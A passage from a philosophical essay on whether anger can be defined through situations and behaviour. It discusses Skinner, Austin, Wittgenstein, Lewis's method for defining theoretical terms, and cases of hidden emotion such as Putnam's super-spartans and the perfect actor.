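Critics also object that infants and animals may not be capable of the evaluations that anger supposedly needs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who deny that emotion requires judgement insist that a theory of emotion should apply to babies and other animals. The baby that screamed when Watson's nurse held its arms presumably had no idea of a wrong, and Azrin's monkeys are unlikely to have thought that the cloth-covered ball had pinched their tails unjustly.

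A defender of this definition could deny that babies and monkeys get angry, but most parents would disagree. The defender could also require a weaker evaluation, so that a baby need only register that something is stopping it from doing what it wants. This is more plausible, and close to what Skinner called restraint, except that it describes the situation from the baby's point of view. But a baby can't tell us how it sees the situation, and an experimenter who infers this from its screams can't then use the evaluation as independent evidence that the screams are angry.

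The philosopher Paul Griffiths suggests a third possibility, that "anger" covers states of different kinds. In his view, some anger is an automatic response that we share with related species, and some depends on more complicated thought. Lyons's theory might then be right about Ruth and wrong about the monkeys.

Chisholm allowed that some simple "expectancies" of infants and animals might be definable by reinforcement and frustration alone. A pigeon that attacks its neighbour when the food stops may have such an expectancy. If so, a definition like Skinner's would work best for the creatures we are least sure are angry.

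## Defining situation, state and behaviour together

Some philosophers think that angering situations and angry behaviour depend on each other in a harmless circle, as buying and selling do. If we explain buying as getting something from a person who sells it, and selling as handing something over to a person who buys it, the explanations are circular. Children still learn both words easily, because they watch people hand over money and come away with bread.

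Critics reduce Skinner's definition to two lines that are like the equations *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*, which any number satisfies. The equations *x* = *y* + 4 and *y* = 10 − *x* also give each unknown in terms of the other, and neither equation alone is enough to find either unknown. Together, however, they have exactly one solution, *x* = 7 and *y* = 3, because they contain two known numbers, 4 and 10. Known numbers don't always produce a single solution, though. The equations *x* = *y* + 4 and *y* = *x* − 4 have infinitely many solutions, and *x* = *y* + 4 and *y* = *x* + 4 have none.

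A circle of definitions is vicious if the definitions are all we have, but harmless if we also have enough from outside the circle, such as examples or words we already understand, to settle what the terms refer to.

The philosopher David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave an example of a harmless circle. We might define the sensation of red as the state that red things tend to produce in someone whose eyes are open in good light, and define red as the property that tends to produce that sensation. Lewis thought both definitions could be correct. Nobody could learn the two words from the definitions alone, but he didn't see why that mattered. In a later letter to the philosopher Colin McGinn, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month June 2018* (2018), he distinguished contexts where circular analysis is a problem from those where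 it isn't, and denied that a concept used to define another must be the more basic of the two.

### Austin's whole pattern

In *Other Minds*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1946) asked how one person can know that another is angry. He was replying to John Wisdom, who had distinguished the physical symptoms of anger, which other people observe, from the feeling, which the angry person has. Austin objected that this distinction leaves out the display of anger.

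He pointed out that we speak of signs or symptoms of a thing only when we contrast them with the thing itself. Dark clouds may be signs of a storm, but once the storm has arrived we no longer talk of signs. A detective looks for clues until he knows who the murderer is, and a confession is not just one more clue. Someone who sees, touches and tastes a loaf in the larder has found the bread itself, not signs of it.

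A twitching eyebrow, a pale face or a tremor in the voice may be a symptom that a man's anger is rising or that he is holding it in. But when he launches into a tirade or hits somebody in the face, he is venting his anger, and Austin did not count these acts as symptoms. We normally say that we *believe* a man is angry when we have only symptoms to go on, and that we *know* he is once he has vented his anger.

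Austin compared being angry with having mumps. He thought that "being angry" describes "a whole pattern of events", which includes the occasion, the symptoms, the feeling, the display, and perhaps other things. In his view, asking which of these is the anger itself is as silly as picking one item from an illness and calling it the disease. He would therefore have rejected both the view that anger is really the behaviour and the view that it is really the feeling.

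The pattern also suggests how someone can learn the word "angry" despite the circularity. According to Austin, we learn to say "I am angry" partly by noticing what has happened to other people, and how they look and act, when they say it of themselves. People who have been watching us also teach us by telling us that we are angry. A child who learns the word this way meets the insult and the blow together, as he meets the buyer and the seller together, so he doesn't have to classify the insult as angering before he can classify the blow as angry, or the other way round.

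But this does not tell us what makes a pattern one of *anger*. Hay fever also has an occasion, symptoms, a feeling and characteristic behaviour. Austin agreed that emotions and diseases differ in their kind of pattern. He thought the feeling in an emotion is especially closely connected with the natural way of venting it, since an angry man has at least a vague impulse to do certain things. He relied on his readers to recognise this connection from having been angry themselves.

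Most readers have, so the answer is fair to them. It is less useful when we don't know the person or animal well. Austin himself said it may be very hard to tell what royalty, fakirs or old boys of Winchester College are feeling unless we have known them a long time. Pigeons and newborn babies are even harder, and they are the cases where we most want a definition.

### Criteria and symptoms

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that inner processes need outward criteria. A *criterion* of a state is something that, because of what the word for the state means, counts in favour of saying that a person is in it. A *symptom*, in Wittgenstein's usage, is something we have learned from experience goes with the criterion. Austin used the word differently, contrasting symptoms with the display.

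In one of Wittgenstein's examples, doctors define angina, in the old sense of a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. The presence of the bacillus in a patient's blood is then the defining criterion of angina, while an inflamed throat is a symptom, because somebody had to discover that the two occur together.

Wittgenstein also discussed toothache. We learn to say that someone has toothache when he does things like holding his cheek. Suppose we later notice that a red patch appears on people's cheeks whenever they do this. If someone asks how we know that the patch indicates toothache, we can answer that it has always appeared when people hold their cheeks. If he then asks how we know that holding the cheek indicates toothache, we soon run out of answers. Wittgenstein thought that we have then reached a convention about how to use the word "toothache".

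For anger, hitting back at someone who has insulted you would be a criterion, and a rise in blood pressure would be a symptom. A scientist who wants to know whether anger raises blood pressure must first identify some angry people, and if Wittgenstein is right, she must ultimately do so by what people say and do in particular circumstances. Behaviour is then more than ordinary evidence of anger. We discovered that a falling barometer indicates a storm, but we did not discover in the same way that people who hit back when insulted tend to be angry.

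A bacillus that defines a disease settles whether a patient has it, but holding one's cheek is inconclusive evidence of toothache, since a schoolboy may do it to get out of an examination. More plausibly, a criterion for a state of mind justifies us in attributing that state unless something in the circumstances counts against it. On this reading, criteria support the claim that behaviour is evidence of anger, but not the claim that being angry just consists in behaving or tending to behave in certain ways.

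Wittgenstein thought we could not always separate criteria from symptoms. If asked which was which, he thought, we could usually answer only by making an arbitrary decision. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which is which, and they may start to define a disease by what was once a symptom. But Putnam denied that doctors changed the meaning of "polio" when they found the virus. If scientists found a brain state that nearly always accompanied anger, Putnam could say they had found out what anger is. Wittgenstein would probably have asked whether they had decided to use the word in a new way.

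Wittgenstein's remarks on expectation suggest a reply to Skinner's doubt that anger is a single class. In one example, a man expects a friend for tea between four and half past. He sees the friend's name in his diary, prepares tea for two, puts out cigarettes in case the friend smokes, and grows impatient towards half past four. Another man might expect a friend without any of this happening. Wittgenstein held that cases of expecting have no one feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do.

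Angry people who shout, fall silent or write bitter letters may resemble one another in this way too. That would explain how we can use one word for all of them, but we cannot tell from resemblance alone where to stop using it, since anger also resembles envy, and envy resembles admiration. Wittgenstein replied to this sort of complaint that ordinary words often have no sharp boundaries. We can draw a boundary if we need one, though it will never quite match how people use the word.

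### Seeing anger in a face

If anger is a pattern with several parts, we may be able to see someone's anger by seeing just one part. The philosopher Mitchell Green suggested this in *Self-Expression* (2007), which Stout quotes and criticises in *Seeing the anger in someone's face*. If a man holds up an apple, he has shown you the apple, even though you can't see its core or far side. Green calls the near side a *characteristic component*, meaning a part that, in suitable surroundings, enables you to perceive the whole by perceiving only that part. He thinks an angry expression is a characteristic component of anger, whose other components may be hidden.

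The obvious objection is that the part can be present without the whole. An actor can produce the expression without the anger, just as somebody could make a hollow shell that looks like the near side of an apple. Green can reply that he is describing normal conditions, in which the expression comes with the other parts of anger.

Stout thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If the observer has to be aware that conditions are normal, she does not perceive the anger just by perceiving the face. If she doesn't have to be aware of this, she is conscious of exactly the same thing whether the man is angry or acting. Stout cannot see how facts the observer is unaware of could turn consciousness of a face into consciousness of anger.

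This argument seems to prove too much. A shopper at a greengrocer's sees apples, although she has never checked whether they are hollow. What she sees depends on what is in front of her as well as on how it looks. If one of them were only a shell, she would be wrong about that one, but she would still see the other apples.

Austin's reply to worries about pretence was more practical. He granted that people sometimes feign emotions, but thought we should suspect it only when something in the case suggests it, such as a motive for deceit that we could investigate. We have rough but established ways of checking, and they often work. Joan, who shouted at her manager to get a larger severance payment, had such a motive, and an observer who heard about the payment would have reason to doubt her anger. If we find nothing like this, the mere possibility of pretence does not stop us from knowing that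 someone is angry. Austin was defending our claims to know, and a pretence that no check could expose raises a further problem.

Stout keeps the idea that we can see anger, but holds that we see it in the act of expression rather than in the resulting look of the face. A good forgery looks just like a real signature, but someone who witnesses a signature watches the person sign. Similarly, a photograph of an angry man may look the same as one of a good actor, but an observer who watches the man's face contract into a scowl may be watching his anger show itself. Stout thinks an actor can have an angry face while he is calm, but nobody can stare *angrily* without being angry.

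Stout thinks that we perceive anger best when we take part in the exchange. For example, we might look away and step back while the other person keeps staring and moves forward. He cites Lynne Murray's experiments, in which two-month-old babies and their mothers interacted over closed-circuit television. When the babies saw a recording instead of the live picture, they became confused, smiled less and looked away more, although their mothers smiled and spoke just as much in the recording. This suggests that the babies noticed whether their mothers were responding to them, but not necessarily that they perceived what their mothers felt.

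A reader can infer from Franklin's letter to Strahan that he was angry, but by Stout's standard cannot see his anger in it, because the letter, like a signature, is only what the process left behind.

Even if Stout is right about perception, his account does not define anger. If staring angrily requires anger, we need to know what anger is before we can say which staring counts as angry. Starting from the feeling doesn't avoid this problem if *Emotion and other minds* is right that we cannot identify how such feelings present their objects without referring to behaviour that expresses them, such as cowering in fear or thumping a table in anger.

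### Lewis's detective

Lewis offered a way to understand the circular definitions that does not depend on having been angry. He imagined a detective in a country house explaining how Mr Body died. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room.

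The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z. The detective tells them that X is the man who gave Z the pipe and that Z is the man who got it from X. This doesn't confuse them, because they understand "attic", "gave" and "pipe". If they learn that the whole story is true only of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, they can conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Lewis calls the new names *T-terms*, because a theory introduces them, and calls all the other words *O-terms*. An O-term is any word that we understood before we heard the theory. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis had explained that it need not describe anything observable, and that we can understand a word without being able to analyse it. His method has four steps:

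1. Write down the whole theory as one long sentence.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, using the same variable for the same term throughout.
3. Put at the front "there is exactly one set of things such that", followed by the variables.
4. Define each new term as the name of whatever fills its place in that set.

If we write only "there is at least one" in the third step, we get a *Ramsey sentence*, named after F. P. Ramsey, who proposed replacing theoretical terms in this way.

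Lewis proposed to define states of mind by the platitudes everyone knows about what produces these states, what they make people do and how they affect one another. He told a story, which he called a myth, in which a prehistoric genius invented a theory of the mind and introduced words such as "anger" to state it. He suggested that these words mean what they would mean if the story were true. He admitted that he had not tested this suggestion. His one piece of evidence was that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, which would be natural if the platitudes connecting mind and behaviour came from the meanings of the words.

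### Anger and fear in five clauses

Skinner's employee, who gets mad when someone criticises his work, can serve as an example. Suppose that everything people know about his anger and fear comes down to this:

1. Criticism of his work tends to put him into anger.
2. A threat to his job tends to put him into fear.
3. Anger makes him more likely to shout at his critic and slam doors, unless he is also in fear.
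4. Fear makes him more likely to agree with his boss and keep out of the boss's way.
5. If anger has made him shout at his boss, he tends to go into fear soon afterwards.

Now write *x* for "anger" and *y* for "fear" throughout. The third clause, for example, becomes "*x* makes him more likely to shout at his critic and slam doors, unless he is also in *y*". If we call the five clauses together *T*(*x*, *y*), the definition is:

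Anger and fear are the *x* and the *y* of the only pair of states for which *T*(*x*, *y*) is true.

The order matters because if we try fear as *x* and anger as *y*, the fourth clause becomes the false claim that anger makes him more likely to agree with his boss. The third clause mentions both states, but we don't need to know what either is to understand the other. We only need to understand words such as "criticism", "job" and "door", and the idea that one thing tends to cause another.

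The two lines that caused the trouble now look like this:

1. An angering situation is one that tends to put him into *x*.
2. Angry behaviour is behaviour that *x* causes.

Both depend on *x*, but neither depends on the other. The definition also excludes hay fever, since criticism doesn't cause it. The boxer and the hired attacker no longer count as angry, unless a state of this kind causes their blows.

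Unlike Watson, Lewis does not need complete lists of stimuli and responses. He needs only enough clauses to pick out the state, and we can then discover its other causes and effects. For example, the five clauses don't include kicking the cat, but if we discover that *x* makes the employee kick the cat, then that is angry behaviour too.

We can add more variables if we need them. Chisholm found that every attempt to repair a behavioural definition of expectation brought in another psychological word. Lewis (1994) says in *Reduction of Mind* that this is no objection, because we can define all the words at once as a "package deal". In the case of Ruth, who thanked her manager because she wanted a reference, one variable might stand for her anger, another for her belief that he had wronged her and a third for her desire for the reference. The clauses would then have to connect all three with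 things we can describe without using the words we are defining.

The other words are not always easy to find. "Criticises", for example, already implies something about what the speaker thinks and intends. That is harmless if we are defining only "anger" and "fear", since O-terms can include other psychological words. But if we want to define *every* psychological word, we will eventually need O-terms that are not psychological.

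Lewis noticed this problem with descriptions of behaviour. Saying that you kicked a ball to a teammate implies that you had certain beliefs and desires. He suggested saying instead that your foot moved in such a way that, if you had been on flat ground with a ball in front of you and a teammate at a suitable distance, the ball would have come within the teammate's reach. This could be true of a mindless machine thrashing about in space. We could describe slamming a door in the same way, by the effect the arm's movement would have on a door within reach. Criticism seems harder to describe this way, because a friend may say the same words as a joke.

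### What the definition costs

Skinner refused to explain behaviour by an inner state, but Lewis's definition requires one. The *x* in the five clauses has to *cause* the employee's shouting and door-slamming, so it cannot just be the tendency to do those things, because, as Braddon-Mitchell objected, a tendency can't cause itself.

Lewis did not specify what sort of state *x* is. In principle it might be electrical activity in a silicon chip, which matters for language models, but he expected that in people it would be a pattern of brain activity. If scientists found that a certain brain state fills the place of *x*, the definition would imply that anger is that brain state. Lewis called his view an identity theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*. He agreed with Putnam that anger causes angry behaviour, but he thought we could define anger before anyone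 had found the brain state that causes the behaviour.

Under this definition, it is informative to say that the employee slammed the door because he was angry. It means that he was in a state that criticism tends to produce and fear can hold in check, and that this state made him slam the door. That could be false, since he might have slammed it because his hands were full.

Skinner could object, as he did to other inner states, that psychologists might as well relate the shouting directly to the criticism. Ramsey observed, and Lewis repeats, that a theory's Ramsey sentence implies exactly the same things in the old vocabulary as the theory itself. This gives Skinner some support, because a psychologist who uses the Ramsey sentence can make every such prediction without the word "anger". But the Ramsey sentence still commits the psychologist to the existence of the states. Skinner would also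 have to drop this commitment and keep only a list of regularities about what happens to the employee and what he then does.

Such a list might have to be long. Suppose the boss threatens in the morning to dismiss the employee, a colleague criticises his work at noon, and the boss withdraws the threat at three o'clock. The five clauses lead us to expect that he will be meek at noon and may slam doors after three, if his anger has lasted and his fear has gone. Skinner could add this regularity to his list. With enough additions he would predict the same behaviour as Lewis, and they would disagree only about whether something inside the employee explains why the regularities hold together.

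The definition may also fit more than one state. Suppose criticism makes the employee feel humiliated as well as angry, and humiliation also makes him shout and slam doors unless he is afraid, with the same fear afterwards. Then either state could be *x*. We could try to exclude humiliation by adding that *x* fades when the critic apologises, but *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several sets of things but more likely to fit none.

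Lewis at first held that if several states fit equally well, the word refers to none of them, just as "the moon of Mars" fails to refer because Mars has two moons. By 1994 he was inclined to say that the word is at least sometimes ambiguous instead. If Griffiths is right that "anger" covers states of different kinds, ambiguity is the more attractive answer, because on Lewis's earlier view nobody would ever have been angry.

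If no state fits the definition at all, "anger" refers to nothing, like "the moon of Venus". Lewis reduced this risk by requiring only that *most* of the platitudes be true. If his detective had said 11:17 instead of 11:37, we would still know whom he was talking about. Similarly, if we require only four of the five clauses, the employee can be angry even if shouting at his boss never makes him afraid. There is no exact number of mistakes at which a word stops referring to anything.

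Lewis was confident that most of our beliefs about states of mind are right, because people have developed them over thousands of years of watching one another. That history is a good reason to trust these beliefs to predict what people will do. It is a weaker reason to think that each word for a state of mind refers to a single state, since several brain processes might together produce the behaviour we attribute to anger, such as slamming doors, and that behaviour would be just as predictable.

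Finally, the five clauses leave out what anger feels like. We could add that *x* feels hot and tense, but if we want to define every psychological word, we must also replace "feels" with a variable and define it by its causes and effects. Austin included the feeling in his pattern, and thought we can know what another angry person feels only if we have been angry ourselves.

Lewis discussed a similar problem about colour, from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a room where everything she can see is black or white, and has learned all the physics that bears on colour and colour vision. When she first sees a colour, she seems to learn something new. Lewis held that she gains the ability to imagine colours but does not discover a fact missing from physics. He could say the same of a woman who knew every platitude about anger but had never been angry. On his view, losing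 her temper for the first time would enable her to imagine anger but would not teach her a further fact about it. Someone who thinks she would learn a further fact can accept all five clauses and still ask whether the employee feels anything when he slams the door.

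## Emotions that show little or not at all in behaviour

An employee whose boss criticises him in front of a customer may smile, carry on working and be furious. Such cases are awkward for anyone who defines emotions by overt behaviour, meaning what others can observe someone do or say. They are awkward for different reasons:

- The silent employee could shout, but he holds it back.
- A widow can do nothing that would bring her husband back, and a man who regrets not visiting his father before he died can't visit him now.
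- A lonely man would talk if he had anyone to talk to, and a homesick man would go home if he could.
- A woman who is enjoying a piece of music sits still and listens, as a bored woman might.
- A paralysed man may be angry but can't move.

### The employee who says nothing

Skinner's definition allows for the silent employee, because in it anger only changes how likely certain acts are. An angry man, he wrote, "may never act in that way". Evidence of his anger would be that he generally behaves "in an angry fashion" on similar occasions, or that he shows minor responses that usually accompany his outbursts, just as a hungry man may be preoccupied with displays of food.

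Whether the words "in an angry fashion" make the definition circular again depends on how openly the man has behaved, since an observer must already be able to recognise anger on the earlier occasions. Suppose his boss has criticised him in front of colleagues ten times, and nine times he shouted, slammed a door or insulted someone. An observer can record the criticism and the outbursts without using the word "angry", so relying on that record is not circular. If he is criticised today and stays quiet while a customer is listening, she has some reason to think he is as ready to shout as ever and the customer is holding him back. She can wait until the customer leaves and see what he does, again without assuming that he is angry.

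But the record is also consistent with his being calm today because he thinks the criticism was fair for once. Skinner's minor responses could help the observer tell which is true. If the man has always drummed his fingers before shouting, and he is drumming them now, he is more likely to be angry. The observer learned this sign from occasions when he did shout, so her reasoning isn't circular. He might also be drumming his fingers because he is embarrassed, though.

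The circularity returns for someone who has never shown anger. Suppose a woman's parents raised her to stay mild whatever happened. She has never had an outburst, so nobody can have learned which of her minor responses go with one. Skinner could look at how other people behave on similar occasions, but he would have to decide which people and occasions are similar enough. The obvious test is whether the occasion would make someone like her angry, which assumes what he is trying to find out.

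Even in the employee's case, the nine outbursts are only evidence that he is angry today. By Skinner's definition, he is angry if shouting and similar responses are unusually strong in him now, which amounts to a claim about what he would do if the customer were not there.

### Moods and Ryle's four kinds of emotion

Moods, which Skinner treated as second-order probabilities, can also stay hidden. Suppose that a dropped plate normally raises the chance that a certain man will shout from 1 to 5 per cent, but raises it from 1 to 40 per cent when he is in a mean mood. If nobody drops a plate or otherwise annoys him, he may behave the same on his mean days as on any other. On Skinner's account, dropping a plate would still be a way to reveal the mood.

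Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gave a more detailed account. He thought that people use the word "emotion" for at least three or four different things:

- *Inclinations*, or motives, are tendencies such as vanity, patriotism or an interest in symbolic logic.
- *Moods* are short-term tendencies that affect nearly everything a person does. Ryle compared a mood to the morning's weather.
- *Agitations*, such as anxiety and embarrassment, are moods in which one inclination conflicts with another or the facts prevent someone from doing what he is inclined to do.
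- *Feelings* are pangs, throbs, glows and the like.

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* divides emotions into inclinations, moods, agitations and feelings, and counts only feelings as occurrences. Vanity is an inclination: a vain man boasts, seeks out eminent people and daydreams about his successes, but he does not have a particular feeling of vanity each time. Ryle remarked that if he did, he would be the first person to notice how vain he was, when in fact he is usually the last.

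Ryle's description of a man vexed by criticism fits much hidden anger. The man may stay this way for weeks, though he eats, works and plays games in between. He keeps relapsing into a state in which he harps on the injustice, daydreams of getting his own back and can't seriously believe that his critic meant well. Much of this could go unnoticed, because Ryle counted private daydreams as well as public acts among the things such tendencies lead people to do.

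Ryle also required that some of these things actually happen, and he thought moods were like indigestion in this respect. A person with indigestion may have pains, feel sick, refuse food or look pale. No single symptom is essential, but a person with nothing of the kind does not have indigestion. By this standard, the man who has had no provocation isn't in a mean mood unless he has at least had some sour thoughts. This is closer to ordinary usage than Skinner's formula, which allows someone to be in a vile mood all day without doing, thinking or feeling anything unpleasant. But if sour thoughts are enough, overt behaviour no longer defines the mood.

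It isn't obvious where an episode of anger fits into Ryle's scheme. Stout (2014), in *Ryle's conceptions of emotional behaviour*, asks about cases such as feeling angry with a friend for betraying a confidence, which is neither a lasting trait nor a mere pang. Ryle might have called it an agitation, in which affection for the friend conflicts with a desire to reproach him. But someone can be angry with a friend without this conflict, and may simply intend to reproach him when they next meet.

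### When no action would help

The idea of an agitation works better for grief. Ryle compared agitation to being thirsty when there is no water, and described one sort of grief as "affection blocked by death". The widow is still inclined to talk to her husband and to listen for his key in the door. If she wrings her hands, the movement is aimless, and Ryle regarded such movements as signs that a person can't do what she is inclined to do.

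Skinner's definition of emotion covers responses that an emotion weakens as well as those it strengthens, so he did not need to find an action that grief makes more likely. A grieving woman may eat less, joke less and lose interest in her work. But flu might change her in much the same way, so the definition has to use her husband's death to distinguish grief from illness. The death is not enough, because a widow who is relieved by it may also catch flu. Philosophers who define grief partly by how a person sees the loss can more easily distinguish this widow from a grieving one.

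Having the right feelings isn't enough for grief. Ryle pointed out that people at the theatre feel real pangs and shed real tears but keep their appetite for chocolates, and he concluded that their distress is make-believe. Their case is the reverse of hidden emotion, since they have the feeling but lack the usual tendencies.

Regret can be harder to detect than grief. The man who didn't visit his father may eat, work and joke as usual, and think about his father only on Sunday evenings. A follower of Ryle could say that the man would visit his father if he had another chance, but he will never have one. Nor could we tell whether he feels regret from how often he now visits his mother. A man who felt no regret but had decided to be a better son would visit her more often, and a man who bitterly regretted his neglect might be too ashamed to visit her at all.

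An observer has more evidence of loneliness and nostalgia. Skinner described loneliness as a mild form of frustration, in which a person can no longer do things that other people used to reinforce. For example, a lonely man has plenty to say but nobody to talk to. His loneliness may be especially deep if he misses one person who gave him affection. An amiable man who has spent a long time among strangers is lonely in a different way.

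Skinner thought nostalgia was partly a drive, like hunger. A man who has left home can't do many of the things he did with the people there, so he becomes more likely to do them when he can. He goes back whenever possible and tells anyone who will listen about his old friends. But he also loses interest in other things he could still do, so Skinner called nostalgia an emotion as well. Ryle said that a homesick person resists suggestions that he should stay away longer, and someone could test this by offering him a ticket home.

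Skinner's account of loneliness is less convincing when the lonely man is at a party where everyone answers him. Skinner would have to say that their answers do not reinforce the things the man is most disposed to say. That may well be right, but an observer could confirm it only by finding out what the man would rather be saying, and to whom.

Quiet enjoyment differs from these cases because nothing is missing or blocked. Ryle's example was a golfer absorbed in his game. The golfer has occasional flutters of excitement, but he would say he enjoyed the whole game, including the time between flutters. Ryle therefore denied that enjoying golf is playing golf and also having a pleasant feeling. The golfer enjoys it because he is doing what he wants and doesn't want to do anything else.

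A friend could test this by interrupting the golfer, or the woman listening to music, and seeing whether they objected. But a man defusing a bomb would also object, and his mind wouldn't wander either. Ryle could reply that the man would gladly hand the job to somebody else if that were safe. That distinction is sensible, and it depends on what the man wants rather than on what he is doing.

### How people learn to name what others can't see

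Skinner had another answer to the problem of hidden emotion, which was that some behaviour is covert. He regarded silent speech as behaviour on too small a scale for others to observe without instruments. The silent employee may be saying "You fool" to himself. But Skinner warned against stretching this idea too far. If a man says that he was on the point of going home, it is hard to see how he could have been going home on a small scale. Similarly, the employee can insult his boss silently but can't slam a door on a small scale.

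If the employee does nothing that anyone could observe, we may wonder how he learned to call his condition anger. Skinner (1945) discussed this problem in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*. An extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* series discusses how people can teach a child to say "toothache" when they have no contact with the tooth. They must rely on what they can observe, such as damage to the tooth, or the child's groans and his hand on his jaw. People also extend words from public things to private ones that are similar in some respect. Skinner thought that nearly all the language of emotion began as metaphor, as when a man describes his rage as "boiling", a word he learned from things like kettles.

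These methods are unreliable, since a child may groan for some other reason. Skinner thought this was why words for private events had never formed a stable vocabulary. Pérez-Almonacid quotes a later behaviour analyst, Baum, who observed that people are often unsure whether they are embarrassed or angry. Pérez-Almonacid objects that Baum treats anger as an event under the skin that the word refers to, the kind of assumption Skinner's analysis was supposed to remove.

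Skinner's account might apply to anger as follows. A boy's heart is pounding as he kicks his brother, and his mother tells him that he is angry. Years later, his heart pounds when his boss criticises him, and he says to himself that he is angry, although he does nothing. But Skinner did not think that such bodily changes reliably distinguish anger from fear. He also suggested that people describe their own inclinations partly by noticing what has happened to them. A man who knows that his boss has just humiliated him, and who notices himself composing a reply, has much better evidence that he is angry than his pulse gives him.

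Other people don't have this evidence, and may have to wait until the employee tells his wife that he was furious. Skinner admitted that inferring a private event from what a person says reverses the usual direction of his science, which predicts responses from independent knowledge of the stimulus. If the employee's remark is our only evidence of private anger and we then use the anger to explain the remark, we have given the kind of explanation Skinner called spurious.

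Skinner insisted that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter", so he could hope that scientists would one day detect such events without relying on behaviour. Until they can, his account allows for hidden anger but gives an observer no way to tell which silent people are angry.

Ryle treats telling someone about a mood as one of the things the mood makes people do. When a man groans "I feel depressed", he is moping aloud, not reporting what he has discovered by watching himself, and we ask whether he is sincere, not whether he observed himself carefully. Ryle thought that a person's friends could usually tell his mood as well as he could if he talked openly and did not "wear a mask". If he hid it even from himself, they were more likely than he was to discover it. But someone may hide a mood from all his friends and still know that he is in it.

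### People who never show pain

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a completely paralysed man may still want to move, and despair because he can't. A behaviourist can reply that the man is disposed to move *if able*. This reply works fairly well, because a doctor can describe a severed spinal cord, or a dose of the paralysing poison curare, without mentioning the man's state of mind. When the curare wears off, we can see whether he attacks the person who gave it to him. If his paralysis is permanent, we can never test what he would have done, but the same is true of a brittle glass that nobody ever strikes.

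Putnam imagined people for whom this reply does not work. His "super-spartans" have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and bead of sweat. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they mention it only in pleasant, steady voices. A behaviourist might answer that we can still say the species feels pain because its children cry before they learn self-control. Putnam then supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the adults' language and sharing their beliefs, so even they never cry.

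Suppose that one adult gives up these beliefs and begins to groan in pain as ordinary people do, but says that his pains are no worse than before. According to Putnam, the behaviourist would have to conclude that it is proper to attribute pain to the whole species only because of this one man, which Putnam thought absurd.

Putnam removed the remaining behaviour by imagining the "X-world", where people won't even talk about pain and pretend not to know what it is. An X-worlder may still think that if the pain goes on for another minute he will scream and disgrace his family. If this story makes sense, pain can exist without any overt sign.

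The behaviourist may say that X-worlders *would* scream if they stopped caring about their families' honour. But this condition, unlike a severed spinal cord, is psychological, so the definition of pain would have to mention another state of mind. Skinner could try to replace this condition with an observable history in which other people punished every groan. That would cover the first super-spartans, who went through years of training, but not their descendants, who needed no training.

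Another reply is that the story is untestable, since nobody could distinguish X-worlders from people who really don't know what pain is. Putnam answered that we couldn't distinguish them *by their overt behaviour*, but might by examining their brains. Suppose human brains give off a newly discovered kind of wave, a simple code turns these waves into English sentences, and the sentences match what people say they were thinking. If the same code turned X-worlders' waves into complaints about pain, we would have good reason to believe they felt it.

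The behaviourist may then object that Putnam has changed the meaning of "pain" to include whatever has the right brain state. Putnam denied this because further evidence could make him withdraw his conclusion, whereas someone who had redefined "pain" would have no reason to reconsider. For example, if scientists found a different wave and decoded it as X-worlders laughing at how they had fooled us with the first one, we would stop trusting the first wave.

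These answers succeed against anyone who thinks only overt behaviour can be evidence of pain. They are less damaging to Skinner, who might have welcomed the waves as a way of making silent speech public. He could say the X-worlder's complaint is behaviour even though nobody can hear it. But he would then be identifying the pain by something that happens inside the X-worlder, and Putnam's example was meant to show that we sometimes have to do that.

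Putnam's case is also stronger for pain than for anger. A pain still hurts even if one has no urge to cry out. People who never hit, insult or snub anyone, but who often think, "If he says that again, I'll hit him," certainly seem to be angry. But if they didn't have that thought, any sense of grievance, or any wish that the other man should suffer or apologise, it isn't clear that they would still feel anything we would call anger. So the example counts against defining anger by overt behaviour, but much less against the view that anger is a tendency that may show itself only in thought.

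Pérez-Almonacid mentions a report by Briggs that the Utku, an Inuit people of northern Canada, do not express anger. They may rarely get angry, or they may get angry and hide it. Someone who defined anger by its expression alone could not distinguish these possibilities. Skinner could, by asking whether their tendency to hurt people was weak or whether something held it back.

### The perfect actor

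X-worlders feel pain without showing it. Perfect pretenders act as if they are in pain when they feel none, and the philosopher Ned Block, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says they show that "no behavioral disposition is sufficient for pain". One can give the same kind of example for anger.

Skinner has a good answer to the case of ordinary actors. A man who plays Othello rages because the script requires it and an audience is watching. He stops when the curtain comes down, and he takes no pleasure in the misfortunes of the man playing Iago. His behaviour may look like an angry man's for two hours, but different conditions control it.

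Suppose a man feels nothing when insulted and bears nobody any ill will, but his teachers have trained him to act angrily after every insult, even when he is alone. He slams doors, thinks up wounding remarks and exclaims "Good!" when his opponent breaks a leg. He also quickly learns new ways to cause his opponent trouble, as an angry man would.

Skinner can't exclude the actor on the grounds that his behaviour is learned, since Skinner thought that most adult anger was learned. The conditions don't exclude him either, because an insult sets off the behaviour in both men. By Skinner's test, damage reinforces the actor's behaviour, so the definition implies that he is angry.

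A behaviourist could accept this and say that a man who would act angrily in every possible situation *is* angry, whatever he claims. This answer has some merit, because if the actor always does what an angry man would do, we may begin to doubt that he bears no ill will. The description of him may even be inconsistent, since someone who goes to such trouble to harm his opponent seems to want him harmed.

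The reply is weaker for pain, because we can more easily imagine someone who always groans at the right moments and feels nothing. A behaviourist could also require the right private events, such as silent curses and a pounding heart. If the actor produced those too, only his feelings or the workings of his brain could distinguish him from an angry man. If he did not, the behaviourist could deny that he was angry, but only by giving up the claim that overt behaviour is enough.

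### Why one case is enough against a definition

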